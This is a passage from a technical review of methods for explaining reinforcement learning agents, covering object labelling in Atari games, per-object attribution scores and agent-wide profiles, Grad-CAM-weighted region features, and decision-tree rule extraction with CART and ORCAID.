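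An Atari console stores the state of a game in 128 bytes of memory, and a program can read object positions from them. In *OCAtari*, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2023) worked out which bytes describe objects by tracking objects on the screen during play, correlating their positions with the memory, and changing single bytes to see what moved. Their software lists each object's category, position, size and colour. At publication, it covered 44 games, and a slower variant that finds objects by colour covered 46.

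Delfosse and colleagues checked the memory method against the colour method, counting an object as correct if the two placed its centre within five pixels of each other. The F1 score combines the share of reported objects that are real with the share of real objects that the method reports. Across seven games, the memory method averaged an F1 score of 94%, while two neural networks that discover objects without labels averaged 77% and 31%.

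However, the objects listed in memory can differ from those on the screen. The ghosts in Ms. Pac-Man blink, and OCAtari deliberately keeps them on its list while they are invisible. This helps a program that tracks objects, but it would mislead an attribution method, which would assign the ghost the scores of whatever is visible in its place. OCAtari also omits fixed scenery, including the maze in Ms. Pac-Man, so rules built on its labels cannot refer to the walls. *Frog Soup* (2025) lists similar gaps for Frogger, where OCAtari leaves out the border between road and river and the five home bases that the frog has to reach.

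### General segmentation models

Templates and memory addresses have to be redone for each game. General segmentation models, trained on huge collections of photographs and videos, could avoid this work and might also label real camera footage. Meta's *SAM 3* (2025) outlines every instance of a concept the user names in a short phrase. According to its model card, it generally performs well without further training but benefits from fine-tuning in niche domains. The artificial graphics of a simulator may well be such a domain.

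Researchers have so far used such models mostly to help agents learn, but the labelling problem is the same. In *Object-Centric World Models from Few-Shot Annotations for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Jelley and colleagues (2025) marked the important objects by hand in about six to twelve frames per game and used a video segmentation model to find them in all other frames. They tried two such models, SAM 2 and Cutie, on 26 Atari games. The models consistently found every object that matters for decisions in 13 of the games, but detection was incomplete in the rest, including Breakout and Ms. Pac-Man. Zhang and colleagues attribute the problems to having several identical objects on screen and to structures such as walls and passages, which this kind of model represents poorly.

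*SegDAC* (Brown and Berseth, 2025) finds objects using a short list of words instead of hand-marked frames. For a simulated robot arm, the list includes "robot", "cube" and "background". One model draws boxes around whatever matches the words, and a variant of SAM then traces the outline inside each box. The number of segments varies from frame to frame because objects hide one another and the detector's confidence fluctuates. A decision tree using these segments would treat an object the detector missed as if it were not in the scene.

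This design tolerates wrong labels because the second model uses only the position of each box. Rule extraction also needs correct labels. If a detector labels the cube as a robot, the rule will refer to the wrong object even if the outline is perfect.

Baghel and Chopra measured naming and location errors together by asking three vision-language models to list the objects and their coordinates in frames from Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders, then comparing the answers with OCAtari's labels. The F1 score was 0.715 for Claude-4-Sonnet, 0.189 for Gemini-2.5-Pro and 0.124 for GPT-4o. Baghel and Chopra deliberately chose difficult frames, so typical frames should give better results, and all three models are now old.

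Enlarging the Atari frames from their native 160×210 pixels to 1280×720 raised Claude-4-Sonnet's score from 0.28 to 0.58 on Pong, from 0.31 to 0.71 on Breakout and from 0.35 to 0.75 on Space Invaders. Most of the Unity agents' camera images are smaller than an Atari frame. A simulator could render each moment a second time at high resolution for the labelling model, but the labels might then include objects too small to appear in the agent's own image, such as a distant cylinder.

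In Fu, Huo and colleagues' *AtariBench* (2026), newer vision-language models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, still often failed to infer which way an object was moving. The benchmark scores how well models play, so it gives no error rate for labels.

The effect of a labelling error depends on how finely the labels divide the scene. Beylier and colleagues corrupted the labels in their car-parking task in three ways: swapping an object's label for another, reassigning an object to the background, and expanding its outline. With coarse classes, reassigning objects to the background did the most damage, probably because each class accounts for a large part of the attribution. With the finest classes, swapping labels did more damage.

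A tree's fidelity may not reveal such errors. If a model always labelled the Unity box as Ground and the floor as Platform, a tree could predict the jumps just as well as with the correct labels, but the two names would be swapped in every rule.

### Adding up attribution inside an object

Once each object has a mask, the simplest way to score it is to add up the attribution inside the mask:

A(o) = Σ Mₚ, summed over all pixels p that belong to object o.

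Here Mₚ is the attribution map's score at pixel p. The Unity method uses sums of this kind, taken separately for each region of the image. Their main weakness is that they favour large objects, as an invented 128×128 frame from the Unity scene shows:

| Class | Pixels | Average score | Sum | Share of attribution | Share of image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground | 8,000 | 0.1 | 800 | 50% | 49% |
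| Sky | 5,184 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 32% |
| Platform | 3,000 | 0.2 | 600 | 37.5% | 18% |
| Collectible | 200 | 1.0 | 200 | 12.5% | 1% |

The floor has the largest share of attribution, at half the total, although its average score is a tenth of the cylinder's. A map with the same score everywhere would give the floor almost as much, because it covers nearly half the image. The cylinder has about ten times the attribution that its area alone would give it.

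Dividing each sum by the number of pixels ranks the cylinder first, but averages are biased against large objects. If the network uses the top edge of the box but not the rest, the unused pixels lower the box's average. The sums' bias toward large objects affects a decision tree less than a reader, since the tree can have a low threshold for a small object. This bias is most misleading when someone ranks objects by importance using their sums.

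In a custom version of Pong, Beylier and colleagues observed that the ball's size affected its share of attribution. When they doubled the ball's size and left the paddles unchanged, its share was much higher even before training. The agent had not yet learned anything, so the increase can't reflect a strategy.

Summing attribution within object masks also discards any attribution that falls outside them. In the same game, three common attribution methods (plain gradients, SmoothGrad and a blur-based method) put more than 60% of their attribution on the background. Layer-wise relevance propagation put more of its attribution on the objects than any of them. Beylier and colleagues chose it as their main method partly for this reason, although a map that concentrates on objects is not necessarily more accurate.

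### Removing the object

Iyer and colleagues score an object by taking it out of the image. Their agents estimate a Q-value for each action, the total future reward they can expect after taking it, with later rewards counting for less. The program paints over one object in the background colour, runs the network again, and computes

w = Q(s, a) − Q(sₒ, a),

where s is the original frame, sₒ is the frame without the object, and a is the action that the agent chose. If the Q-value is 12 with a cherry on the screen and 9 without it, the cherry's score is +3. If painting over a ghost raises the Q-value from 12 to 15, the ghost's score is −3. Iyer and colleagues call objects with positive scores "good" and those with negative scores "bad". Sundar subtracts in the opposite order, so the same cherry would score −3.

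This score doesn't automatically grow with an object's area, and its sign adds information that a Grad-CAM map lacks. Iyer and colleagues say that scoring k objects takes 2k runs of the network, but k + 1 are enough because the original frame needs to be run only once. The Unity scene would need only a few runs per frame. Because the Unity agents choose actions by probability, the natural measure would be the change in the probability of jumping.

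The sign of an object's score is easy to misread. Suppose a ghost approaches from the left and Pac-Man goes right. With the ghost on the screen, the Q-values are 10 for right and 2 for left. Without it, they are 12 and 13. The ghost's score for "right" is 10 − 12 = −2, so it is classed as a bad object and seems to count against going right, even though the agent would have gone left without it. The score measures whether an object is good for the agent's prospects. Explaining the choice requires the difference between the Q-values for right and left, which is +8 with the ghost and −1 without it. SARFA, by Puri and colleagues, addresses this problem by measuring how an alteration affects the chosen action relative to the others.

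Removal can also hide an object's importance. If either of two pellets is enough to attract Pac-Man, painting over one changes little, and both seem unimportant. The edited frame may also look unlike anything from training. Taking the box out of the Unity scene would leave the gold cylinder floating, and the network's response to such an image may be a poor guide to its normal behaviour. Sundar fills the gap more smoothly, working inwards from the object's outline and giving each pixel a weighted average of its known neighbours, but this can't fix an impossible scene.

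Sundar also tested these maps against others, including Grad-CAM, on an agent playing Ms. Pac-Man. Like a deletion score, the test altered 9×9-pixel patches of the frame, starting with the most important, and recorded how far the agent's preference for its original action fell. Object removal did best over one full episode. Grad-CAM did worst, scoring below zero at some steps.

This casts some doubt on the Unity method, which depends on Grad-CAM, but the evidence is limited. The test scores maps by how well they predict the effect of altering the image, which favors object removal because it computes its scores from that same effect. The test also covers only one game. Sundar suspects that Grad-CAM suits networks trained to match images with labels better than networks trained to estimate rewards. The Unity agents' networks output action probabilities, much as a classifier outputs label probabilities,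 so Grad-CAM may work better on them than on networks that estimate rewards.

Object scores do not necessarily help people either. Iyer and colleagues showed 40 participants short clips of Ms. Pac-Man and asked whether a set of object maps belonged to the clip they had just watched. Participants answered correctly 61% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing. In a second task, those shown object maps predicted Pac-Man's next move correctly 58.0% of the time and those shown ordinary screenshots 56.5%, a difference that was not significant.

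In one of the ten test scenes, the maps helped a lot. Three quarters of the screenshot group expected Pac-Man to turn left for a cherry, while 60% of the map group correctly predicted it would continue down towards the pellets. Iyer and colleagues point out that the maps showed objects only as light or dark shapes, so participants often couldn't tell what an object was.

Sundar later added the names. A program fills in a template with the object that most strongly supports or opposes the current action. In one example, a pellet to the right "strongly supports" Pac-Man's move. Like the rules for the Unity agent, these sentences contain an object, a direction and an action. But each sentence describes a single frame, and nothing checks whether the pattern holds in others.

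### Attribution profiles of whole agents

Beylier and colleagues average object scores over many frames to describe an agent as a whole. They work with the last hidden layer of the network, just before the output. Layer-wise relevance propagation first divides the output's score among the units of this layer. The program keeps the smallest set of units S that accounts for at least 90% of the total and traces each of these units back to the pixels. The profile gives every object o the value

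h(o) = (1/|X|) · Σₓ Σₖ Rₖ(x) · Σₚ Rₚ⁽ᵏ⁾(x),

where x runs over the set of frames X, k over the units in S, and p over the object's pixels. Rₖ(x) is the relevance of unit k to the output, and Rₚ⁽ᵏ⁾(x) is the relevance of pixel p to unit k. For example, if two units have relevances of 0.6 and 0.3, and the ball receives 50% of the first unit's pixel relevance and 20% of the second's, the ball scores 0.6·0.5 + 0.3·0.2 = 0.36 in that frame.

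Every frame must show all the objects under study, with none overlapping. An absent object would score zero merely for being absent, and pixels where objects overlap could count toward either one. Beylier and colleagues used a fixed set of 50 frames per environment, so differences between two profiles come from the agents, not the images. But the profile leaves out every other situation. For the Unity agent, it would exclude all frames in which the agent is still turning to find the box.

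They compared four learning algorithms on Breakout, Pong, Space Invaders and Ms. Pac-Man, training ten agents for each combination. A2C and PPO learn a policy directly from recent experience. DQN and its variant QR-DQN learn Q-values and train repeatedly on a stored buffer of past experience. All agents had the same convolutional layers. In Breakout, attribution at first moved from the bricks and the score display to the ball and the paddle under every algorithm, before the agents' scores had noticeably improved. Later the algorithms diverged:

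| Algorithm | Attribution on the bricks | Approximate game score | Change in score with recoloured bricks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2C | about 20% | 400 | close to 0 |
| PPO | about 20% | 400 | close to 0 |
| DQN | about 60% | 200 | close to −100% |
| QR-DQN | about 60% | 400 | close to −100% |

For the last column, Beylier and colleagues changed the colour of the bricks in the trained agents' game, and the DQN and QR-DQN agents lost nearly all their points. Altering a similar number of pixels in the score display and the wall above the bricks had no measurable effect on any agent. QR-DQN is the most telling case because it scored as well as A2C and PPO in the normal game, so its weakness could not be detected from that score.

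Recolouring the bricks made no difference to the A2C and PPO agents, although 20% of their attribution fell on the bricks. Some of that 20% may be an effect of size, since the bricks fill a large part of the screen. It is also possible that these agents use the position of the bricks and ignore their colour, a dependence that recolouring would not reveal.

The experience buffer accounts for part of the difference. When Beylier and colleagues trained DQN with smaller buffers, attribution on the bricks fell from about 60% to about 25%, and the agents coped better with recoloured bricks. The effect was weaker for QR-DQN. Three other attribution methods also showed high attribution on the bricks in DQN and QR-DQN, although for A2C and PPO, SmoothGrad gave the bricks more weight than the other methods did.

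Beylier and colleagues used a custom Pong game to test whether a profile predicts what an agent does when it has to choose. They trained A2C agents in two versions of the game, each with two balls. In the first, only the first ball earned points and the second was a distraction. In the second, the agent also gained a point each time it hit the second ball and lost one each time it missed. Agents trained in the first version had more attribution on the first ball, and those trained in the second had more on the second ball.

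They then gave 20 agents from each version 100 trials in which an agent could reach either ball but not both. The agents most often went for the ball with more attribution, and swapping the balls' colours did not change this. Agents trained with the distracting ball still had some attribution on it and sometimes hit it, though hitting it had never earned them a reward. The size bias matters less here than in Breakout, because the test compares two small balls.

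Beylier and colleagues also profiled PPO agents that control a simulated human arm using a camera and joint sensors. When the task was to press one of four fixed buttons, the joint sensors received more attribution than the image. An agent can learn where fixed buttons are and reach them without looking. Other agents, trained with buttons that shifted randomly by 10 cm, had significantly higher attribution on the buttons. Gradient maps showed a difference in the same direction, but the statistical test was inconclusive.

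## From map and object labels to a decision tree

An attribution profile shows how much an agent depends on each object, but not where the object must be for the agent to act. A rule such as "jump if the box is close" needs both. Hachaj and Piekarczyk therefore add up the attribution separately for each object class and each region of the image, and fit decision trees to the resulting shares.

### Setting the grid

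The procedure begins with the grid of regions, whose size depends on the attribution map, not the camera image. Along a side of b map cells, the algorithm draws dividing lines after ⌊b/3⌋ and ⌊2b/3⌋ cells, omitting any line that would create an empty region. A side of one cell therefore gives one region, a side of two gives two, and any longer side gives three.

Rounding can make the outer regions unequal. On a side of ten cells, the lines fall after cells 3 and 6, so the regions are 3, 3 and 4 cells long. The algorithm then moves the first line to make the outer regions equal, which gives 4, 2 and 4. On a side of four cells, moving the first line would leave no cells in the middle region, so the algorithm moves the second line instead, which gives 1, 2 and 1.

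The grid follows the map because a grid based on the image could split a map cell between two neighbouring regions. The cell's single value would then count in both, even though the map doesn't show which one mattered.

In region names, North means the top of the view. In a three-by-three grid, Center is the middle region and South is the region below it, just in front of the agent. The table shows the algorithm's output for the twelve Unity agents, using the map sizes calculated earlier.

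| Camera resolution | "Simple", region lengths in cells | "Simple", Center's share of the image | "Nature", region lengths in cells | "Nature", Center's share of the image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48×48 | 1, 2, 1 | 25% | 1, 1 | no Center |
| 56×56 | 2, 1, 2 | 4% | 1, 1, 1 | 11% |
| 64×64 | 2, 2, 2 | 11% | 1, 2, 1 | 25% |
| 96×96 | 4, 2, 4 | 4% | 3, 2, 3 | 6% |
| 128×128 | 5, 4, 5 | 8% | 4, 4, 4 | 11% |
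| 192×192 | 8, 6, 8 | 7% | 7, 6, 7 | 9% |

The same region name can refer to very different parts of the view. Center covers a quarter of the image for the "Simple" agent with a 48×48-pixel camera, but only 4% for the one with a 56×56-pixel camera. A rule that mentions Center_Platform is therefore hard to compare between agents without checking their grids.

### Weighting the pixels

Next, the algorithm enlarges the map to the size of the segmented image, so that every pixel p has a class label and a map value Mₚ between 0 and 1. Two parameters control how much each pixel counts. The exponent α, which is at least 1, shrinks small values more than large ones. With α = 2, for example, 0.2 becomes 0.04, 0.9 becomes 0.81, and 1 stays 1. The threshold t, between 0 and 1, then removes whatever is still too small. The weight of a pixel is

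g(Mₚ) = Mₚ^α if Mₚ^α ≥ t, and 0 otherwise.

The feature for region R and class s is the class's share of the region's total weight:

F(R, s) = Σ g(Mₚ) over the pixels of class s in R / Σ g(Mₚ) over all pixels in R.

For R = South and s = Platform, this gives the feature South_Platform. Nine regions and four classes give 36 features.

Hachaj and Piekarczyk's pseudocode reverses the comparison with t. It keeps values below t, but they describe α and t in the text as a filter against low values. The text must be right, because the trees with t = 0 worked about as well as the others. No map value is below 0, so the printed pseudocode would have discarded every pixel at t = 0 and left those trees nothing to split on.

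An invented region illustrates the effect of the parameters. It has four Ground pixels, each with a map value of 0.2, and two Platform pixels, each with a value of 0.9.

| Setting | Ground, sum | Platform, sum | Platform's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every pixel counts equally | 4 | 2 | 0.33 |
| α = 1, t = 0 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 0.69 |
| α = 2, t = 0 | 0.16 | 1.62 | 0.91 |
| α = 1, t = 0.3 | 0 | 1.8 | 1.00 |
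| α = 1, t = 0, all map values halved | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.69 |

The box covers a third of the region in every row, but its share of the attribution ranges from 0.33 to 1.00. South_Platform can therefore be high even when the box covers only a small part of the South region, if that part is bright on the map.

The two parameters also interact, because the threshold applies after the exponent. At α = 1, a threshold of 0.5 removes map values below 0.5. At α = 5, the same threshold removes values below about 0.87, since 0.87⁵ ≈ 0.5. Hachaj and Piekarczyk tried 24 combinations, with α at 1, 2, 3 or 5 and t from 0 to 0.5 in steps of 0.1. Little or no filtering usually worked best. For nine of the twelve agents, α = 1 gave the best match with the agent's decisions, alone or in a tie, and no best setting had t above 0.3.

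### What the division discards

In the last row of the table, every map value is halved, but Platform's share is still 0.69 because the factor of one half cancels from the numerator and denominator. Any other factor would cancel too, and with t = 0 this holds for every α.

As a result, the features don't show how much one region mattered compared with another. Suppose the South region contains the brightest part of the map, while the only pixel above zero in the North region is a Sky pixel with a value of 0.01. North_Sky is then 1.00, the highest possible value, although the North region hardly influenced the action. The features show that a region was unimportant only when all its weights are zero, because the features are then 0 too. A threshold above zero makes this more common, so it preserves a little information about a region's importance. Dividing by the total for the whole image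 would preserve much more.

By calculation, the "Nature" agent at 48×48 has a map of 2×2 cells and a grid of 2×2 regions, so each region coincides with one cell. All pixels in a region then have the same weight, which cancels out. With t = 0, the features should equal those of a method without a map, except where a cell is exactly zero, and α should have no effect.

The published results fit this prediction. At t = 0, the trees for this agent matched the network's choice in 91.1% of cases at all four values of α. This lack of variation is also good evidence that the agent's map has 2×2 cells, not the 4×4 that the article lists for its resolution. At 56×56, where the "Nature" map has 3×3 cells, agreement varies only from 96.2% to 96.6%, possibly because 56 is not divisible by three, so a region can include a line of pixels from a neighbouring cell.

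### The unweighted variant

For the unweighted variant, Hachaj and Piekarczyk replace the attribution map with a same-sized map of ones. Each feature is then a class's share of the region's area, which is 0.33 for Platform in the worked example. The parameters α and t have no effect, because 1 to any power is 1 and no tested threshold exceeds 1.

The variant keeps the same grid, so the two methods differ only in how they weight the pixels. Its features are easier to read. If South_Platform is 0.6, the box covers 60% of the South region, and a person can check this by looking at the frame. Trees built on these features matched the agents almost as well as trees built on the weighted features.

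### How CART grows a tree

Each recorded frame now provides a row of features and the agent's choice for one action output. Hachaj and Piekarczyk fit the tree with CART (Classification and Regression Trees), using a Python library whose documentation page, scikit-learn's *Decision Trees*, sets out the calculation. CART starts with all frames in one group and looks for the test that best separates the actions. It measures how mixed a group is by its Gini impurity,

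H = Σₖ pₖ·(1 − pₖ),

where pₖ is the share of frames in the group with action k. This is the probability of mislabelling a randomly chosen frame if one guesses its action at random in proportion to the shares. It is 0 when all frames have the same action and 0.5 when two actions are equally common.

A test splits the group into a left part, where the feature is at or below a threshold, and a right part, where it is above. CART scores the test by the average impurity of the two parts, weighted by their sizes:

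G = (n_left/n)·H_left + (n_right/n)·H_right.

Take ten invented frames, in four of which the agent jumps, and the test "South_Platform ≤ 0.5".

| Group | Frames | Jump | Stay on the ground | Gini impurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the split | 10 | 4 | 6 | 0.48 |
| South_Platform ≤ 0.5 | 6 | 1 | 5 | 0.28 |
| South_Platform > 0.5 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0.38 |

The weighted average after the split is 0.6·0.28 + 0.4·0.38 = 0.32, down from 0.48. With a threshold of 0.2 instead, the left part might contain three frames without a jump, and the right part four with a jump and three without. The average would be 0.34, so CART would choose the threshold of 0.5. With 1,000 frames and 36 features, CART compares up to about 36,000 such tests for the first split. It picks the best one, repeats the search in each part, and stops when a part contains only one action or reaches a limit the user has set.

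CART chooses the best test at each node without looking ahead, even if a worse one would have led to a better tree two levels down, because finding the best possible tree is computationally intractable in general. According to the scikit-learn documentation, small changes in the data can also produce a completely different tree. A published tree is therefore one readable approximation of the agent's decisions, and a slightly different recording might have produced another with different tests.

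Some simple relationships are hard to represent with CART because each test uses a single feature. For example, a sensible steering rule might be "turn left if there is more of the box on the left than on the right", which compares West_Platform with East_Platform. CART has to approximate this comparison with a series of steps, such as "West above 0.3 and East below 0.3, or West above 0.6 and East below 0.6", and each step adds nodes to the tree.

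Rare actions can also bias the tree. The scikit-learn documentation recommends balancing the classes before fitting, because trees are otherwise biased towards the common ones. The Unity agent needs to jump only after it reaches the box, so jumps may well be rare in the recording, but Hachaj and Piekarczyk don't mention balancing.

### One tree for each action output

Each of the Unity agent's three action outputs needs its own tree. Separate trees lose nothing in principle, since the network computes each output from the image and not from its other decisions. But they make it harder to see how actions combine, such as whether the agent always moves forward when it jumps.

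CART can also grow a single tree that predicts several outputs in each leaf, choosing tests that reduce the average impurity across all outputs. According to scikit-learn, this trains faster and is often more accurate when the outputs are related. A joint tree would suit the unweighted variant, where all three trees have the same features. In the weighted method, each output has its own attribution map and therefore its own 36 features, so a joint tree would choose from 108 features, three of them named South_Platform.

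### Depth limits

A tree of depth 4 has at most 16 leaves, so it yields at most 16 rules of up to four tests each. Hachaj and Piekarczyk limited their printed trees for moving and turning to this depth. They describe depth as a trade-off, because a deeper tree can follow the network more closely but is harder to understand. More actions and more object classes tend to make the tree deeper. Their example is an agent that can choose from a dozen directions of rotation.

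Each additional level of depth also doubles the number of frames needed to fill the tree, and the scikit-learn documentation suggests starting with a depth of three. With 1,000 frames, the leaves of a full tree contain about 62 frames on average at depth 4 and about four at depth 8. Rules based on four frames are likely to reflect chance features of the recording.

Another way to keep a tree small is to grow it fully and then prune it. The standard method minimises R + λ·L, where R is the tree's total impurity, L is its number of leaves, and λ is the penalty per leaf. It removes a branch if doing so raises R by less than it lowers λ·L.

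The Unity article doesn't make clear whether its reported accuracy is for trees limited to depth 4 or for deeper ones. If it is for deeper trees, the printed rules may match the agent less closely than those trees do.

### Computing cost

For C action outputs, S classes, I pixels per image and N frames, Hachaj and Piekarczyk give the cost as

O( C·S·(I + N·log₂ N) ).

The term with I covers the attribution map and the summing of pixels, and the term with N covers the fitting of the tree. But this formula counts the image work only once, while the algorithm has to do it for every frame. The cost should be

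O( C·S·N·(I + log₂ N) ).

The correction changes which step takes the most computation. For 1,000 frames of 64×64 pixels, I is 4,096 and log₂ N is about 10, so nearly all the work goes into preparing the features. Unity exports the trained network in ONNX format, and Hachaj and Piekarczyk had to convert it to Keras before they could compute the gradients for the attribution maps.

Fitting a tree takes little compute by comparison. The experiment involved 900 trees, one for each combination of setting (24 parameter settings plus the unweighted variant), agent (twelve) and output (three). Hachaj and Piekarczyk refitted each tree 1,000 times on an ordinary PC, leaving out a different frame each time.

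### Why the tree cannot replace the agent

Hachaj and Piekarczyk raise the idea, for future work, of discarding the network and letting a small tree control the agent. They say this would require a tree that performs almost identically to the network and a fast, lightweight implementation of Grad-CAM.

A bigger obstacle than speed is that the tree depends on the agent's own network. To compute the tree's inputs for a new frame, a program has to run Grad-CAM on that network. By then the network has already selected an action, so the tree can't save any work. If the map is computed for the chosen option, as the pseudocode suggests, the program needs the network's output before it can compute the tree's inputs.

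The weighted tree can therefore describe decisions but can't make them without the network. The unweighted variant needs only class labels, which the simulator supplies, so its three trees could control the agent on their own. Hachaj and Piekarczyk tested the trees only on recordings of the network's behaviour, where a wrong answer from a tree has no effect on the next frame.

### The rules for the Unity agent

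The published trees are for the "Simple" agent with a 64×64 camera, using α = 1 and t = 0.3. This agent's map has 6×6 cells, so each of the nine regions covers 2×2 cells. Hachaj and Piekarczyk follow two frames through all three trees. In the first frame the agent is some way from the box, and in the second it is close enough to jump.

Both frames lead to "forward" in the first tree. According to the paper, the path requires Platform in the Center, Ground in the South, a low share of Collectible in the Center, and some Ground in the SouthEast. The paper summarizes this as the agent moving forward when it has ground under its "legs" and the box and cylinder in front of it. That summary doesn't quite fit the path, because a low share of Collectible in the Center could mean either that the cylinder is small and distant or that it isn't visible at all.

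The second tree predicts no turn for both frames because neither the left nor the right side has enough Platform or Collectible. This makes sense when the box is straight ahead. But as stated, the rule also applies when the box is behind the agent and both sides are empty, which is when the agents turn to search for it. Either the full path includes another test, such as Platform in the Center, or the tree is wrong when the box is behind the agent.

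The jump tree classifies the two frames differently. In the first, the South region has too little Platform, and the SouthEast has some Ground and no Sky, so the path ends at "stay on the ground". In the second, the South has plenty of Platform and relatively little Ground, so the path ends at "jump". Hachaj and Piekarczyk conclude that the agent jumps once it is close enough to the box.

An invented frame shows what these tests measure. Suppose the four map cells in the South region cover 100 pixels each:

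| Cell | Map value | Platform pixels | Ground pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 1.0 | 100 | 0 |
| Top right | 0.8 | 100 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 0.4 | 50 | 50 |
| Bottom right | 0.2 | 0 | 100 |

The threshold of 0.3 removes the bottom-right cell. Platform's total is 100 + 80 + 20 = 200 and Ground's is 20, so South_Platform is 0.91 and South_Ground is 0.09. If the tree predicts a jump when South_Platform is above 0.6 and South_Ground is at or below 0.2, it predicts a jump for this frame. The floor still covers 150 of the region's 400 pixels, so the low South_Ground value doesn't mean that the floor has almost vanished from the region. In the unweighted variant, South_Ground would be 0.38 and the frame would fail the South_Ground test.

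The tests on the SouthEast region are harder to explain. The task is symmetric between left and right, so a rule about the lower right corner should have a counterpart for the lower left, but Hachaj and Piekarczyk mention none. The agent may tend to approach the box from one side, or CART may have picked up a coincidence in the 1,000 frames. Hachaj and Piekarczyk also don't explain why Sky in the lower right corner should matter for a jump.

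In the tree drawings, each node has a histogram of the tested feature's values in the recorded frames, coloured by action, with an arrow marking the threshold. For a single frame, a second arrow marks that frame's value. Readers can see whether the threshold separates two clear groups or cuts through a mixture, and how typical the frame is. They can also trace which recorded frames determined a split and look at them.

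### Continuous actions

All of this assumes that the agent chooses from a short list of options, but many agents output a number, such as a steering angle. CART can handle numbers by replacing the Gini impurity with the average squared error and storing the mean action in each leaf. The tree then gives the same angle for every frame in a leaf, and the angle jumps at each threshold, so approximating a smooth steering movement requires many leaves.

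Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues (2026), in *ORCAID*, change both parts of the tree. Their splits can be slanted, with tests of the form

w₁·x₁ + w₂·x₂ + … + wₙ·xₙ ≤ b,

which combine several inputs in one comparison. "More of the box on the left than on the right" would be a single test of this kind. Each leaf holds a linear formula for the action instead of a constant. The inputs are state vectors, lists of measured quantities such as positions and speeds, not images.

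ORCAID runs the agent and groups the states it visits into clusters, so that common situations don't dominate the data. It then creates new states by adding random noise to the cluster centres and records the agent's action in each. To find a split, it tries many random slanted lines, fits a linear formula on either side of each, and keeps the line with the smallest weighted error. If that error is too large, an optimisation routine adjusts the line. ORCAID then drops inputs that contribute little to the formulas and merges neighbouring leaves if one formula fits both almost as well as two.

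In the last stage, the extracted rules control the system in place of the agent. ORCAID records the states where their actions differ strongly from the agent's, adds those states to the data with the agent's actions as the correct answers, and refits the rules. This technique, called DAgger (dataset aggregation), corrects small errors that would otherwise lead the system into states missing from the original data.

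In Mountain Car, a standard exercise in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to escape from a valley, the example result has just two rules:

- If any of three slanted conditions holds, the acceleration is 0.8x + 0.4.
- Otherwise, it is 0.6x − 0.5v − 0.9.

Here x is the position and v is the velocity. Because ORCAID scales its inputs to between 0 and 1, the first formula is always positive and the second is always negative, so the rules amount to pushing right in some states and left in all others. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues report that the rules perform as well as the original agent.

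The evaluation compared ORCAID with CART trees that went through the same DAgger process on nine control tasks. The table shows how much of the original agent's reward each model earned when it was in control, and the model's size, which is the number of tests and coefficients needed to write it down.

| Task | ORCAID, reward | ORCAID, size | CART, reward | CART, size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 98% | 24 | 99% | 185 |
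| Pendulum | 92% | 59 | 93% | 1,625 |
| Lunar Lander | 90% | 316 | 39% | 4,099 |
| Inverted Pendulum | 84% | 19 | 85% | 848 |
| Inverted Double Pendulum | 103% | 146 | 5% | 4,147 |
| Reacher | 80% | 457 | 56% | 3,328 |
| Swimmer | 90% | 62 | 95% | 2,384 |
| Hopper | 89% | 720 | 17% | 4,238 |
| Half Cheetah | 78% | 3,215 | 47% | 6,032 |

CART scores about as well as ORCAID in four tasks, but with far larger trees, and it fails almost completely in the Inverted Double Pendulum, where small errors topple the poles. The size measure somewhat overstates the size of CART's trees, since it adds one unit per input for every leaf, although a CART leaf holds only constants. This overstatement is too small to explain the size differences in Pendulum or Swimmer.

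A small size doesn't guarantee that people can read the rules. For Swimmer, a simulated chain of links with two motors, one of the simplest models has a single split:

0.2·θ₁ + 0.7·θ₂ + 0.2·u − 0.6·v + 0.2·ω₁ > 0.4,

where θ₁ and θ₂ are the angles of the joints, u and v are the velocities of the tip in two directions, and ω₁ is the speed at which the first joint turns. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues look at the two largest coefficients and interpret the condition as "folded, with little upward movement", the phase in which the swimmer generates thrust. This is plausible, but it ignores three of the five terms, and a sum of angles and speeds has no everyday meaning. They had language models rate the readability of the rules and left a study with people for later.

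Parts of ORCAID would be difficult to transfer to the Unity agent. ORCAID adds noise to a state and queries the agent for an action, but there is no simple way to turn altered region-class features back into an image the network could process. The DAgger stage would work for the unweighted variant, but the weighted features would still require running the network at every step. Most Unity agents also have 36 features, more than the 17 inputs in ORCAID's largest task.

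The attribution map would also need to change. Grad-CAM discards negative values, so a map for a steering angle would show only what increases the angle, for example what pushes the agent to the right. The method would need a second map, computed for the negative of the angle, to show what pushes the agent to the left.

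## Trees that split on object positions, Shapley values or filters

The rules for the Unity agent test what share of the attribution in one part of the view falls on the box or the floor. A tree can split on other quantities, and the choice determines what a reader learns from it. A rule such as "the ball is 12 pixels to the right of the paddle" is easier to picture than a share of attribution, but a program has to locate the ball and the paddle first. A tree can also split on numbers taken from inside the agent's network, which doesn't require locating objects, but the meaning of those numbers may be unknown.

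### Sprites found by colour

In *Explaining Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents In The Atari Domain*, Sieusahai and Guzdial (2021) fitted trees to Rainbow agents playing 13 Atari games. Rainbow is a version of DQN that combines several later improvements. The trees split on the positions and speeds of sprites, the small images that make up the games' screens.

To find the sprites, a program shrinks each frame to 105×80 pixels and takes the most common colour as the background. It then groups neighbouring pixels of the same colour and treats each group as a sprite. The sprite's position is that of its lowest, leftmost pixel, and its speed is the change in position since the previous frame. This method needs no manual labelling and doesn't use attribution.

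Sieusahai and Guzdial prove that this step loses no information, because one can rebuild the frame from its groups of pixels. The proof is little evidence that a tree will work, since raw pixels also contain the whole frame and a tree on raw pixels is unreadable.

They recorded each agent in 25 games, each starting with a different number of idle steps, from 0 to 24. They also ran a version with sticky actions, in which the game repeats the previous action instead of the agent's choice with a probability of 0.25. This makes the games more varied. The table shows how often the trees chose the same action as the agent, first on a held-out fifth of the recordings and then on five new games with 25 to 29 idle steps.

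| Game | Held-out fifth | Held-out fifth, sticky | New games | New games, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantis | 89.5 | 81.6 | 96.2 | 90.0 |
| Gopher | 93.5 | 84.6 | 98.1 | 83.4 |
| Breakout | 92.3 | 85.6 | 98.2 | 96.3 |
| Star Gunner | 87.5 | 73.9 | 95.0 | 82.4 |
| Pong | 90.3 | 82.4 | 90.0 | 83.6 |
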